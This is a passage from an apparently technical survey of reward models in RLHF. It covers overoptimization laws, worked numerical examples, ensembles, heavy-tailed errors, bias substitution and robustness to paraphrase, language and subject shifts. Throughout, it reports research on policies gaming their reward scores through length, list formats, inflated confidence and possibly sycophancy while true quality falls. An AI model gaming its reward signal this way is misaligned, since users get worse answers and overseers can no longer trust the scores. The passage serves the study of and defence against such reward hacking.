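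As with prefix scores, the probe would have to predict more than a rating of the text so far can. Fitting the same probe to the base model would show whether training on comparisons had added anything. If the probe succeeded, the tester could remove the probe's direction from the hidden states of the prefix and see whether the score of the full response changed. A failure would be harder to interpret, since *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a probe's performance also depends on the number of examples and how many contain the relevant signal.

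Testing whether a reward model represents the annotator requires a different design. A standard reward model receives only the prompt and response, so its hidden state is the same no matter who labelled the pair. If each annotator wrote their own prompts, a probe could still identify the annotator from the prompt, but that would not show that the model represents an annotator judging the response.

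The tester would therefore need the kind of reward model proposed earlier, trained with descriptions of the annotators and with some kinds of annotator held out. The test could follow *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which uses probes on language models to predict how demographic groups answer survey questions. It tests the probes on groups absent from their training data, against a baseline that ignores the group. Each description should also fit many people. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that a language model given annotators' age, gender, race and education improved mainly for people with a unique combination of these traits, which suggests that it was using the combination to identify individuals.

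A probe would easily find the description of the judge because it is in the input, so the decisive test is to swap hidden states between descriptions. Suppose a sign error lowers the score by 3 points when the description is of a mathematician and by 0.5 when it is of a hurried reader. The tester would replace the hidden states for the hurried reader's description with those for the mathematician's. If the model uses a representation of the judge, the penalty should rise toward 3. The swap should also lower the penalty for a false claim that only non-mathematicians would reject. If it only made the model stricter in general, both penalties would rise.

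## What each interpretation predicts when a policy is optimized against the score

Probes and controlled edits test a reward model on responses chosen in advance. Optimization searches for responses that score highly, so it tends to find whatever the score rewards besides quality. The four interpretations differ on what that is, so they predict different failures and remedies.

### Gold reward rises, then falls

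Studies of this problem track the proxy reward, which is the learned score the policy is trained to raise, and the gold reward, which is the standard researchers use to judge the result. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured both in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project to provide the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

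If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

> best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)
>
> reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Gold reward climbs roughly in proportion to d, levels off and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. With larger proxy reward models, b was smaller, so gold reward peaked later and higher. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

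This pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits policies trained by direct preference optimization and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

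KL divergence is a fair measure of effort only within one method. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out the most that any method can gain. For the optimal policy π and reference policy π₀, the gain in score is

> β · [KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

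This follows from writing the score as β times the log ratio of the two policies plus a constant, then subtracting its average under π₀ from its average under π. The researchers estimated the limit for one summarization task and one safety task, using only samples from the reference policy. Best-of-N came close to the limit at every KL divergence, although the largest divergences required nearly 10,000 samples per prompt. PPO, its variant GRPO and direct preference optimization fell well short of the limit.

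### A worked example

A small model shows how a score can be informative and still cause a downturn. Suppose each response has two properties, q and s, which vary independently across the policy's responses with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model and the user value them differently:

> score = q + 0.75·s
>
> true utility = q − 0.5·s²

Here q is substance, and s could be length, measured from the policy's usual length. The reward model always prefers longer responses, while the user dislikes responses that are longer or shorter than usual.

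The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.75²), or 1.25. Let t be the number of standard deviations by which a response's score exceeds the average. Responses with a given t have, on average,

> q = 0.8·t
>
> s² = 0.64 + 0.36·t²

because q correlates with the score at 1/1.25 and s at 0.75/1.25. Before selection s² averages 1, so the gain in utility from selecting high scores is

> 0.8 · (average of t) − 0.18 · (average of t² − 1)

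For the best of N = 10 draws from a normal distribution, t averages 1.54 and t² averages 2.71. The first term is then 1.23 and the second 0.31, which leaves a gain of 0.92. For N = 50 the two averages are 2.25 and 5.27, and for N = 1,000 they are 3.24 and 10.63.

| N | KL divergence | Gain in score | Gain from q | Loss from s | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.92 | 1.23 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
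| 50 | 2.93 | 2.81 | 1.80 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.05 | 2.59 | 1.73 | 0.86 |

The gain peaks between N = 50 and N = 60. Substance keeps improving after that, but the growing length reduces the gain by more than the better substance increases it. At a few hundred thousand draws, the user would be no better off than with a single random response.

Optimal training with a KL penalty gives the same kind of curve. It moves the average of q by 1/β and the average of s by 0.75/β without changing their spread, and the gain in utility is d · (1.13 − 0.36·d), which has the same form as the best-of-N formula from 2022.

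The example also separates two effects that Gao, Schulman and Hilton distinguished. The first is that selection favours high s as well as high q, so only 64 percent of the gain in score is a gain in q. This effect alone would make utility lag behind the score but never fall. The second is that large values of s do harm, which accounts for the entire downturn. They attributed a in their formulas mainly to the first effect and b to the second.

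Weakening the KL penalty quickly magnifies the proxy reward's errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that training on the proxy reward produces the same policy as training on the gold reward, except that each response's probability is multiplied by e^(error/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty, and then normalized. Before normalization, a response that the proxy overrates by 1 becomes about 7 times as likely when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1.

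### The same score under four interpretations

What the score q + 0.75s represents depends on what s is and how the reward model came to give it a weight of 0.75.

Under the quality interpretation, true utility is q, and s is random error that has no effect on the user. The policy drifts toward better responses and toward responses that the reward model happens to overrate. Gold reward never declines, and reaches 2.59 at N = 1,000. More comparisons or a larger reward model would shrink the error. Independent error of this kind only slows the rise in gold reward, so the downturn in the 2022 experiments counts against this interpretation as a complete account of those proxies.

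Under the surface interpretation, the weight on s comes from a pattern in the training data that stops holding during optimization. Suppose the comparisons came from terser responses, with s averaging −0.75. Among those, longer responses were generally better, and the best linear fit to the true utility is q + 0.75s. Optimization makes the policy's responses longer, and gold reward starts to fall once they are so long that the pattern has reversed.

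More comparisons of the same terse responses would produce the same weight of 0.75 on s. A larger reward model might learn the curve instead of a straight line. The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on the optimized policy's responses. After best-of-50 selection, s averages 1.35 and the best straight-line fit there is roughly q − 1.35s, so the new labels would make the weight on s negative.

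Eisenstein and colleagues observed drift of this kind in policies trained with PPO. In their dialogue data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses used a particular list format. Training against three of five reward models raised that share to roughly 50 percent. When the reward was the average of five reward models, summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the source. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer opportunities for error.

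On the annotator interpretation, the annotators themselves value s, and their choices follow q + 0.75s exactly. The policy drifts toward whatever they like, or toward the Borda winner if they disagree. Gold reward keeps rising to 4.05 when the same annotators judge it, but turns down at about N = 50 when it is measured by the user's utility. More comparisons, a larger reward model and fresh samples reproduce the same weight on s as long as the same people supply the labels. Only different annotators, or the same ones with more time or information, would change that weight.

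*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI judges pass on their blind spots in the same way. The 2022 experiments could not test for a gap between labels and intentions, because the same reward model supplied both the labels and the gold reward.

On the forecast interpretation, s could be how firmly a response promises a good outcome. Firm promises raise the rater's expectations, so the policy makes more of them, and gold reward measured by outcomes starts to fall when users act on promises that prove false. Collecting more ratings before the outcome would repeat the mistake, but collecting them afterwards could correct it. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots support both predictions. Under immediate feedback, their customers became more satisfied but worse off.

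A forecast of how an unfinished response will end becomes outdated as training changes the policy that writes the rest. Developers could fix this with fresh completions from the current policy, but not with new annotators. The problem arises only when they optimize the policy against the scores of unfinished responses.

| What the score mostly represents | More comparisons of the same kind | Larger reward model | New annotators | Fresh samples with new labels |
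|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality plus random error | Helps (tested with a gold reward model) | Helps (tested with a gold reward model) | Helps only as extra data | Helps only as extra data |
| Forecast of consequences | Repeats the mistake | Repeats the mistake | Helps if they see the outcome (tested mostly in simulation) | Helps only with outcomes |
| Annotators' choices | Copies them more closely | Copies them more closely | Helps (no controlled test) | Copies them more closely |
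| Surface features | Little help if the pattern always holds | May help | Little help on the same responses | Helps (calculated, not tested) |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated the effect of fresh samples. If developers split training into k rounds and retrain the reward model on new labels before each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an additional gain of b·d·log k, or 1.39·b·d for four rounds. This assumes that a and b stay constant and that d adds up across rounds, neither of which the researchers tested. New rounds would not recover what is lost to random error, which affects a.

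### How much more comparisons can help

The 2022 study found that more data improved gold reward but gave no formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a formula that covers both the number of comparisons M and the KL divergence K:

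> gain in gold reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The theory assumes a large pool of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is suitable. The policy receives the results of M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt, and picks a suitable response.

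The limit from K comes from a standard inequality. For any positive number t, a policy at KL divergence K from one that ignores rewards satisfies

> t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the best value, t = √(2K)/σ, gives σ√(2K). To raise the average reward, the policy has to concentrate on rare responses, and in a normal distribution responses become much rarer with each further increase in reward.

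The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about the other responses, so their expected value is just the average. The policy's expected value therefore cannot exceed that of the best of about 2pM random draws, and the expected maximum of n normal draws is at most σ√(2 log n).

Under this formula, more data brings sharply diminishing returns. When 2pM is 1,000, the gain is at most 3.72 standard deviations, and a thousand times as many comparisons raises that limit only to 5.26. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves a gain within a constant factor of the limit, even when the labels contain Bradley-Terry noise.

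The formula implies that K, which measures how hard the policy is optimized, should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K leaves information unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-N, where K is about ln N − 1, doubling the comparisons justifies doubling N. Since p is an idealization that is hard to measure, the rule gives how fast N should grow but not where it should start.

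To test the effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N selection reached at any N.

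For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak. A line in log M explained 99.0 percent, a line in √M 80.3 percent, and a line in M 57.1 percent. Across all the settings tested, including noisy labels and a simulated KL penalty, the line in √(log M) explained between 94.7 and 99.2 percent.

These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they only weakly separate √(log M) from log M, because log M runs from 6.4 to 12.6 in this range and its square root is almost linear in log M there. With noisy labels, log M fitted the results for the smallest proxy slightly better. The fits concern the height of the peak, not the N where it occurred, so they support the formula's data term more directly than the rule for setting K. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training as future work.

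The theory predicts that expected gold reward will level off rather than fall as a policy is optimized against the score. In the proof, a response's score is its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so optimizing the score harder can never lower expected gold reward. A downturn is therefore a sign that the reward model departs from the best estimate its comparisons allow, for example by extrapolating a pattern in response length beyond the lengths it was trained on.

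### Larger judges and judges that reason

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, asked whether reward models that write out their reasoning are more robust when a policy is optimized against them. They trained policies to write short stories, and at each step a judge chose between two new stories. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit users' votes on stories. Its verdicts served as labels for the judges, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

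At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of human-written stories more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average difference was 126 Elo points, which implies winning about 67 percent of the time, and the uncertainty intervals excluded zero in five of the eight comparisons. After the peak, ratings fell by an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with verdict-only judges.

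More accurate checkpoints of the same judge did not always train better policies either. A reasoning judge checkpoint with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3 percent. Raychev and colleagues caution that the reasoning and non-reasoning judges were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference in their results.

Increasing the judge's size helped more reliably. In a fit to the results, each doubling was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for verdict-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges, and larger verdict-only judges kept helping even when they were bigger than the policy. Larger policies trained with a reasoning judge peaked sooner, at about step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and about step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one. This doesn't contradict the 2022 finding on policy size, which concerned the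 KL divergence at which policies peaked, not the training step.

Training used fresh responses throughout, but the judge never received new labels on them, so the study does not test the fresh-sample remedy. It does illustrate the annotator problem. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge began with the same line, and the gold evaluator still rated them highly. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the story from the verdict-only side 42 times. Eighty pairs are too few to show that the advantage disappears, but the result leaves open whether the gold evaluator and the verdict-only judges simply had a preference in common.

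### Averaging several reward models

Developers often average the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) in the hope that a policy cannot fool all of them at once. Averaging reduces errors that differ between models. If n reward models have independent errors, each with variance v, the error in their average has variance v/n, but an error they all share stays the same size however many models there are.

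Suppose each reward model computes q + 0.75s plus an independent error of its own, with variance 1 and no effect on the user.

| Score used for best-of-N | N at the peak | Peak gain in utility | Gain at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | About 300 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Average of five | About 80 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| No individual errors | About 55 | 1.03 | 0.86 |

Averaging barely raises the peak but moves it to a smaller N, because the cleaner score also selects more efficiently for s. At N = 1,000 the ensemble does worse than a single model. Real ensembles help more than this one, because the individual errors in real reward models are often harmful in themselves. A developer who switches to an ensemble should still recheck the best N.

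Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run. With best-of-N selection on summaries, separately pretrained ensembles beat the starting policy 90 percent of the time according to a larger reward model, compared with 87.3 percent for ensembles sharing a pretraining run and 85.3 percent for a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning, gold reward fell in many runs with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. Policies still drifted toward lists, length and copying with separately pretrained ensembles, because the members all rewarded these features.

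Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general result that as the ensemble grows, the policy's gold reward approaches what training on the members' shared average score would give, at a rate of 1/√n. Adding members therefore doesn't remove a bias in that average. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with several language models as evaluators. Their combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell. Members built on the same base model are especially likely to share errors because reward models inherit so much from it.

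### When a KL limit may not protect

Limiting KL divergence protects the user only if large errors in the score are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose a policy wants to raise its average score by about 1 through errors alone. It can give a total probability of 1/t to responses with errors above t. If such responses originally had probability P, then with ε = 1/t the cost is

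> KL = ε · ln(ε/P) + (1 − ε) · ln((1 − ε)/(1 − P))

| Chance of an error above t | KL cost at t = 10 | KL cost at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Light tail, P = e^(−t) | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Heavy tail, P = 1/t³ | 0.37 | 0.013 |

With the light tail, this strategy's KL divergence from the reference policy approaches 1 as t grows. Spreading the same gain over moderate errors reduces the divergence, but only to 0.31 at best. With the heavy tail, the divergence falls toward zero, so the policy can raise its score by any amount while staying almost identical to the reference policy. It answers normally 999 times in 1,000 and exploits an enormous error once, so its average utility is about the same as before training. Selecting responses above a high score threshold has a similar result, since nearly all of the top scores come from errors when the errors are heavy-tailed.

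Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores of responses written by a language model followed a roughly normal distribution, which has light tails. Results for random text were less clear for the larger model. The researchers also searched for high-scoring strings of tokens but found none worth exploiting, because using the best string 1 percent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Stronger searches or newer reward models might give a different result.

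If errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, the theory predicts that weakening the KL penalty keeps increasing utility as long as better responses exist. Gold reward fell in the 2022 experiments, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors there depended on utility. In the worked example, every quantity has light tails, but the score's error is not independent of utility because it involves s, which also lowers utility.

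Optimizing against a score can fail even when its errors are unbiased. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is exact for very good and very bad responses but has large random errors, averaging zero, for middling ones. Almost all of the highest scores then go to middling responses. Heavy-tailed errors can make a KL limit useless, but quality probably declines more often because the error grows along with something the user dislikes.

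### Removing one bias can strengthen another

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that penalizing length to correct a policy's drift toward longer responses did not relieve overoptimization and may have made it worse. Lamparth and colleagues offer an explanation they call reward bias substitution, in which the policy shifts to other features that still raise the score.

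They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and a Skywork reward model, and subtracted up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. The table gives averages over four runs. Calibration is the chance that the policy states more confidence in a correct answer than in an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
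| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Calibration | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a multiple-choice benchmark would not have revealed the damage. Confidence and trivia accuracy stayed the same when the model was trained without the length penalty, which shows that the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that expressions of doubt make responses longer, and reward models already tend to score them lower. Responses endorsing a user's bad behaviour were also about 125 characters shorter than others, so a length penalty could plausibly encourage sycophancy too, but sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment.

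Developers usually check a correction on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no statistic computed from such a set can reveal whether the correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true reward of every response.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the score adds 1 point per unit of length and 1 per unit of confidence, and the correction removes the points for length. The true reward falls by 0.25 per unit of length and by 1 per unit of confidence. Two reference policies have the same averages and spread for length and confidence. Length and confidence are unrelated in the first policy, but they have a correlation of −0.5 in the second, so its shorter responses tend to be more confident. With β at 1, optimal training changes the averages as follows.

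| Reference policy | Length, before and after correction | Confidence, before and after correction | Effect on true reward, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features unrelated | +1, then 0 | +1, then +1 | −1.25, then −1 |
| Shorter is more confident | +0.5, then −0.5 | +0.5, then +1 | −0.625, then −0.875 |

The correction helps the first policy by 0.25 and hurts the second by 0.25. In the second, the reward for length had been keeping confidence down, so removing that reward let confidence rise. Both cases use the same audit set of responses, scores, features and true rewards, so every benchmark result computed from it is identical. The actual proof uses four reference policies and produces four outcomes: a bias removed cleanly, an improvement with a side effect, a relocated bias and an overcorrection.

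Examining the optimized policies distinguishes these outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that it is enough to measure how true reward, and each of the other unwanted features, changes between the policy trained on the original score and the one trained on the corrected score. In practice, they recommend using best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two reference policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

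None of the 30 published mitigation papers in the survey reported all of this evidence. A re-evaluation of one method found that it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. But within individual prompts, the four strongest of the five reward models now favoured shorter responses, and in three of them this length bias was stronger than the original one. With one reward model, best-of-N accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

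The recommended test still requires an independent measure of true reward, which is easier to find for trivia than for advice. It also covers only the features the tester chose to track, so it could miss a bias that moves to another feature.

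## What each interpretation predicts on unfamiliar inputs

Inputs can be unfamiliar to a reward model even when nobody optimizes a policy against its score. A user may write in Spanish, ask about a subject missing from the comparisons, or want a kind of answer that the annotators disliked. Researchers call such a difference between training data and later inputs a distribution shift. The interpretations differ in which shifts they predict will make the model's scores less reliable.

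In the table, a score "breaks" if the response that suits the new setting no longer tends to score higher.

| What the score represents | New wording or language | New subject matter | Responses from a new policy | New users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Holds | Holds if the network knows the subject | Holds | Holds if the prompt says what they want |
| Forecast | Holds | Breaks if outcomes differ there | Breaks for unfinished responses | Breaks if they act differently |
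| Annotators' choices | Holds unless annotators care about the wording | Breaks where annotators are often wrong | Holds unless it exploits their mistakes | Breaks if their tastes differ |
| Particular words | Breaks | Breaks if the words don't carry over | Breaks if it uses other words | Breaks if they dislike the words |
| Length and format | Holds | Breaks if longer answers aren't better there | Breaks if its long answers are padded | Breaks if they want short answers |

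Surface features need two rows because a long answer is still long after translation. A score based on length can therefore pass a paraphrase or translation test that a score based on particular words would fail.

### Explicit and implicit models on the same shifts

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both kinds on the same 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and both fitted more than 99 percent of them. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the test responses using as little of the original wording as possible, or translated them into French or Spanish. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and found 39 kept the original meaning.

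Each test had 18 matched comparisons, with three random seeds for each language model. The researchers called a comparison a tie if the two accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

| Test pairs | Explicit accuracy (%) | Implicit accuracy (%) | Explicit wins | Ties | Implicit wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2 | 64.6 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
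| French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |

Explicit models did better on chat, regardless of how GPT-4.1 reworded the chat text. Implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. A third kind of model, which scores a response by the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the response is correct, behaved much like the explicit models.

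### Why implicit scores depend on particular words

The explanation is how one training step changes the scores of other responses. In an explicit model with fixed hidden states, each step moves the head's weights toward the preferred response's hidden state and away from the rejected one's. The words of a new response therefore affect its score only through its hidden state. If "certainly" and "yes" have similar hidden states, training the model to prefer "yes" also raises the score of "certainly".

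An implicit score comes from the probabilities a language model assigns to words. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" 40 percent of the time, "certainly" 30, "no" 20 and "nope" 10. A small training step that favours "yes" over "no" raises the logit for "yes" by ε and lowers the logit for "no" by ε. Keeping the sum of the probabilities at one then lowers every log probability by 0.4ε − 0.2ε = 0.2ε.

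| Answer | Change in implicit score, in units of βε |
|---|---|
| yes | +0.8 |
| no | −1.2 |
| certainly | −0.2 |
| nope | −0.2 |

The gap between "yes" and "no" grows by 2, but the gap between "certainly" and "nope" doesn't change. Razin and colleagues prove that the second gap stays constant throughout training when responses are one token long and hidden states are fixed. An implicit model therefore ranks two words that never appeared as responses in training no better than chance, while an explicit model can rank them correctly if its hidden states are well organized.

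With longer responses, the effect can reverse. The change in score is then a sum over all pairs of one token from the new response and one from the training responses. For a token in the preferred response, an identical token in the new response raises the score if the two contexts have similar hidden states. A different token that would have been likely in the same place can lower it. Synonyms are often likely in the same place, so favouring a response can lower the score of its paraphrase.

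The researchers tested this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They trained reward models to prefer answers such as "A truthful reply is yes" over answers such as "My judgement: no", then tested them on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. Implicit models ranked only about 2 percent of them correctly, although they had ranked all the original answers correctly.

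A coincidence in wording may help explain why the result is so far below 50 percent. Half of the rejected training answers began with "My" and none of the preferred ones did, so training would have lowered the probability of opening with "My". Both of the preferred paraphrases also began with "My". The result still supports the claim that implicit scores depend on particular words, but ordinary paraphrases rarely conflict with the training data in this way. On UltraFeedback, the implicit models stayed above chance.

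### Checking an answer without being able to produce it

A rival explanation for the weakness of implicit models is that they might have to learn to write correct answers in order to recognize them, because raising a response's implicit score means raising its probability. If so, an explicit model would have the advantage on tasks where writing an answer is harder than checking it.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is generally believed to be hard in large networks. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a valid and an invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit models were right 99.3 percent of the time and the explicit ones 98.0 percent. But when the researchers sampled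 one route per network from the implicit models, none was valid.

The implicit score makes this possible because it measures change from the reference policy. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 0.2 means only that a valid route has become about e², or 7.4, times as likely relative to an invalid one. If the reference policy produced a valid route once in a billion attempts, the trained model could score every valid route above every invalid one and still produce a valid route only about seven times in a billion.

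Two other differences also did not explain the gap in a test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The gap remained when the explicit model used the hidden states of all tokens instead of only the last token's, and when the implicit score left out the reference policy.

### What the domain results do to the surface account

Implicit models did not lose to explicit models on mathematics and code, although they should have if depending on particular words simply made a score worse. This suggests that robustness to wording and transfer between subjects are separate properties. An explicit model may learn a direction in its hidden states that separates good chat from bad chat in any wording, but this direction may have little to do with whether code works. An implicit model's dependence on particular tokens may do no harm if the same tokens also go with better responses in the new subject.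 Razin and colleagues leave the cause open.

The implicit models' largest advantage, on RewardBench mathematics, is the least reliable. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that every preferred solution in that set puts its final answer in a box, while every rejected one puts it under an "Answer" heading. The implicit models may have favoured boxes, or the explicit models may have favoured headings strongly enough to hide some ability to judge the mathematics. The two kinds tied on RewardMATH, so the advantage on code is better evidence.

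The gap between explicit and implicit reward models was larger when they were trained on 1,000 RewardMATH comparisons. Both kinds reached about 97 percent accuracy on new RewardMATH pairs, but on RewardBench mathematics the explicit models reached 98.8 percent and the implicit ones 51.5 percent. Neither kind reached 50 percent on chat. What the explicit models learned therefore carried over between mathematics datasets but was not a general measure of quality.

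### Rewrites and noise in stronger reward models

Wu and colleagues tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models of early 2025 with 28 kinds of edits that should not change which response is better. They paraphrased text, introduced typos, put quotation marks around everything, and renamed variables in programs. In some cases, accuracy fell below chance. After 18 of the 28 edits, the scalar model that had ranked highest no longer did.

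If quotation marks raised or lowered a response's score by a fixed amount, adding them to both responses would not change the difference between the scores. A change in ranking therefore means that the edit affected how the network scores the rest of the text. Swapping the boxed answers and headings instead moves this formatting from the right solution to the wrong one. The swap lowered one model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent, which is strong evidence that its scores depended partly on a surface feature. The model still ranked most pairs correctly when the formatting favored the wrong solution, so its scores also carried some information about correctness.

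To reduce this brittleness, the researchers trained a reward model with an added penalty on the squared difference between its scores for a response and for a paraphrase of it. The table compares this model with a standard one trained on the same human ratings.

| RewardBench subset | Standard, original (%) | Standard, edited (%) | With penalty, original (%) | With penalty, edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
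| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's benchmark score by 5 to 12 points. Outside the safety subset, other edits caused most of the drop, and the penalty reduced their effect too, although paraphrases were the only edits used in training. A language model judge preferred responses selected by the penalized model, or written by policies trained with it, over the standard model's equivalents up to 59 percent of the time. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) used the same benchmark to compare other training methods on reward models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

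A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing may come from outdated labels rather than a fault in the reward model. If annotators preferred a response because it was better written, a language model that rewrites both responses may remove the difference. A score that measured quality perfectly would then disagree with the original label. New judgements of the paraphrased pairs would show how much of the drop comes from outdated labels.

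A reward model's scores can also get worse without changing the ranking. If typos shrink the gap between two responses' scores from 2 to 0.5, the order is unchanged, but the predicted share of annotators who prefer the better response falls from 88 to 62 percent, and training a policy on the score favours that response less strongly. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measure this change in predicted share for every pair of responses, across ten kinds of realistic disturbance. To test whether the average drop could be chance, they randomly flip the signs of the individual changes many times and count how often the resulting average drop is at least as large as the observed one.

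They also divide the average drop by its standard deviation, because a large test can detect trivial effects. With 1,000 pairs, a drop of only 0.1 standard deviations gives a test statistic of 3.2, which is highly significant. A reward model fails the audit only if the drop is significant and larger than a margin the user has chosen. Zang and colleagues report that the risks they measured affected the policies trained with these models. But some loss of confidence may be appropriate, since typos can also make people less sure which response is better.

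### Other languages

*M-RewardBench* (2024) translated an English benchmark for reward models and found that the models performed significantly worse in other languages. They did better with higher-quality translations and in languages with more available text. This suggests that part of the drop occurs because the network processes some languages less well, which is consistent with all of the interpretations. The problem has become smaller, since *CroCo* (2026) reports that a newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model outperforms the models tested in *M-RewardBench*.

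*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compared scores across 23 languages, using evaluators that included four scalar reward models, and reports a bias toward languages with less available text. A Bradley-Terry model's zero point can differ between prompts, so such a shift is hard to interpret when the prompt changes language along with the response. A clearer test would keep the prompt fixed and compare the scores of an English answer and its translation.

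### New subjects and familiar personas

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran an early and unusually broad test of reward models on new subject matter. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets and used LLaMA-30B for most of the reward models. Many transferred well, including one trained to judge Python programs that scored 84 percent on questions about American history.

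The exceptions were tests designed to separate following instructions from sounding like a typical helpful person. In a simplified example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and says not to answer in capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often gave the disobedient response a higher score. They also gave higher scores to common misconceptions, and to accurate answers when the prompt had asked for inaccurate ones. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models favoured personas resembling internet text. Larger models transferred better between subjects but did no better, on average, on these tests.

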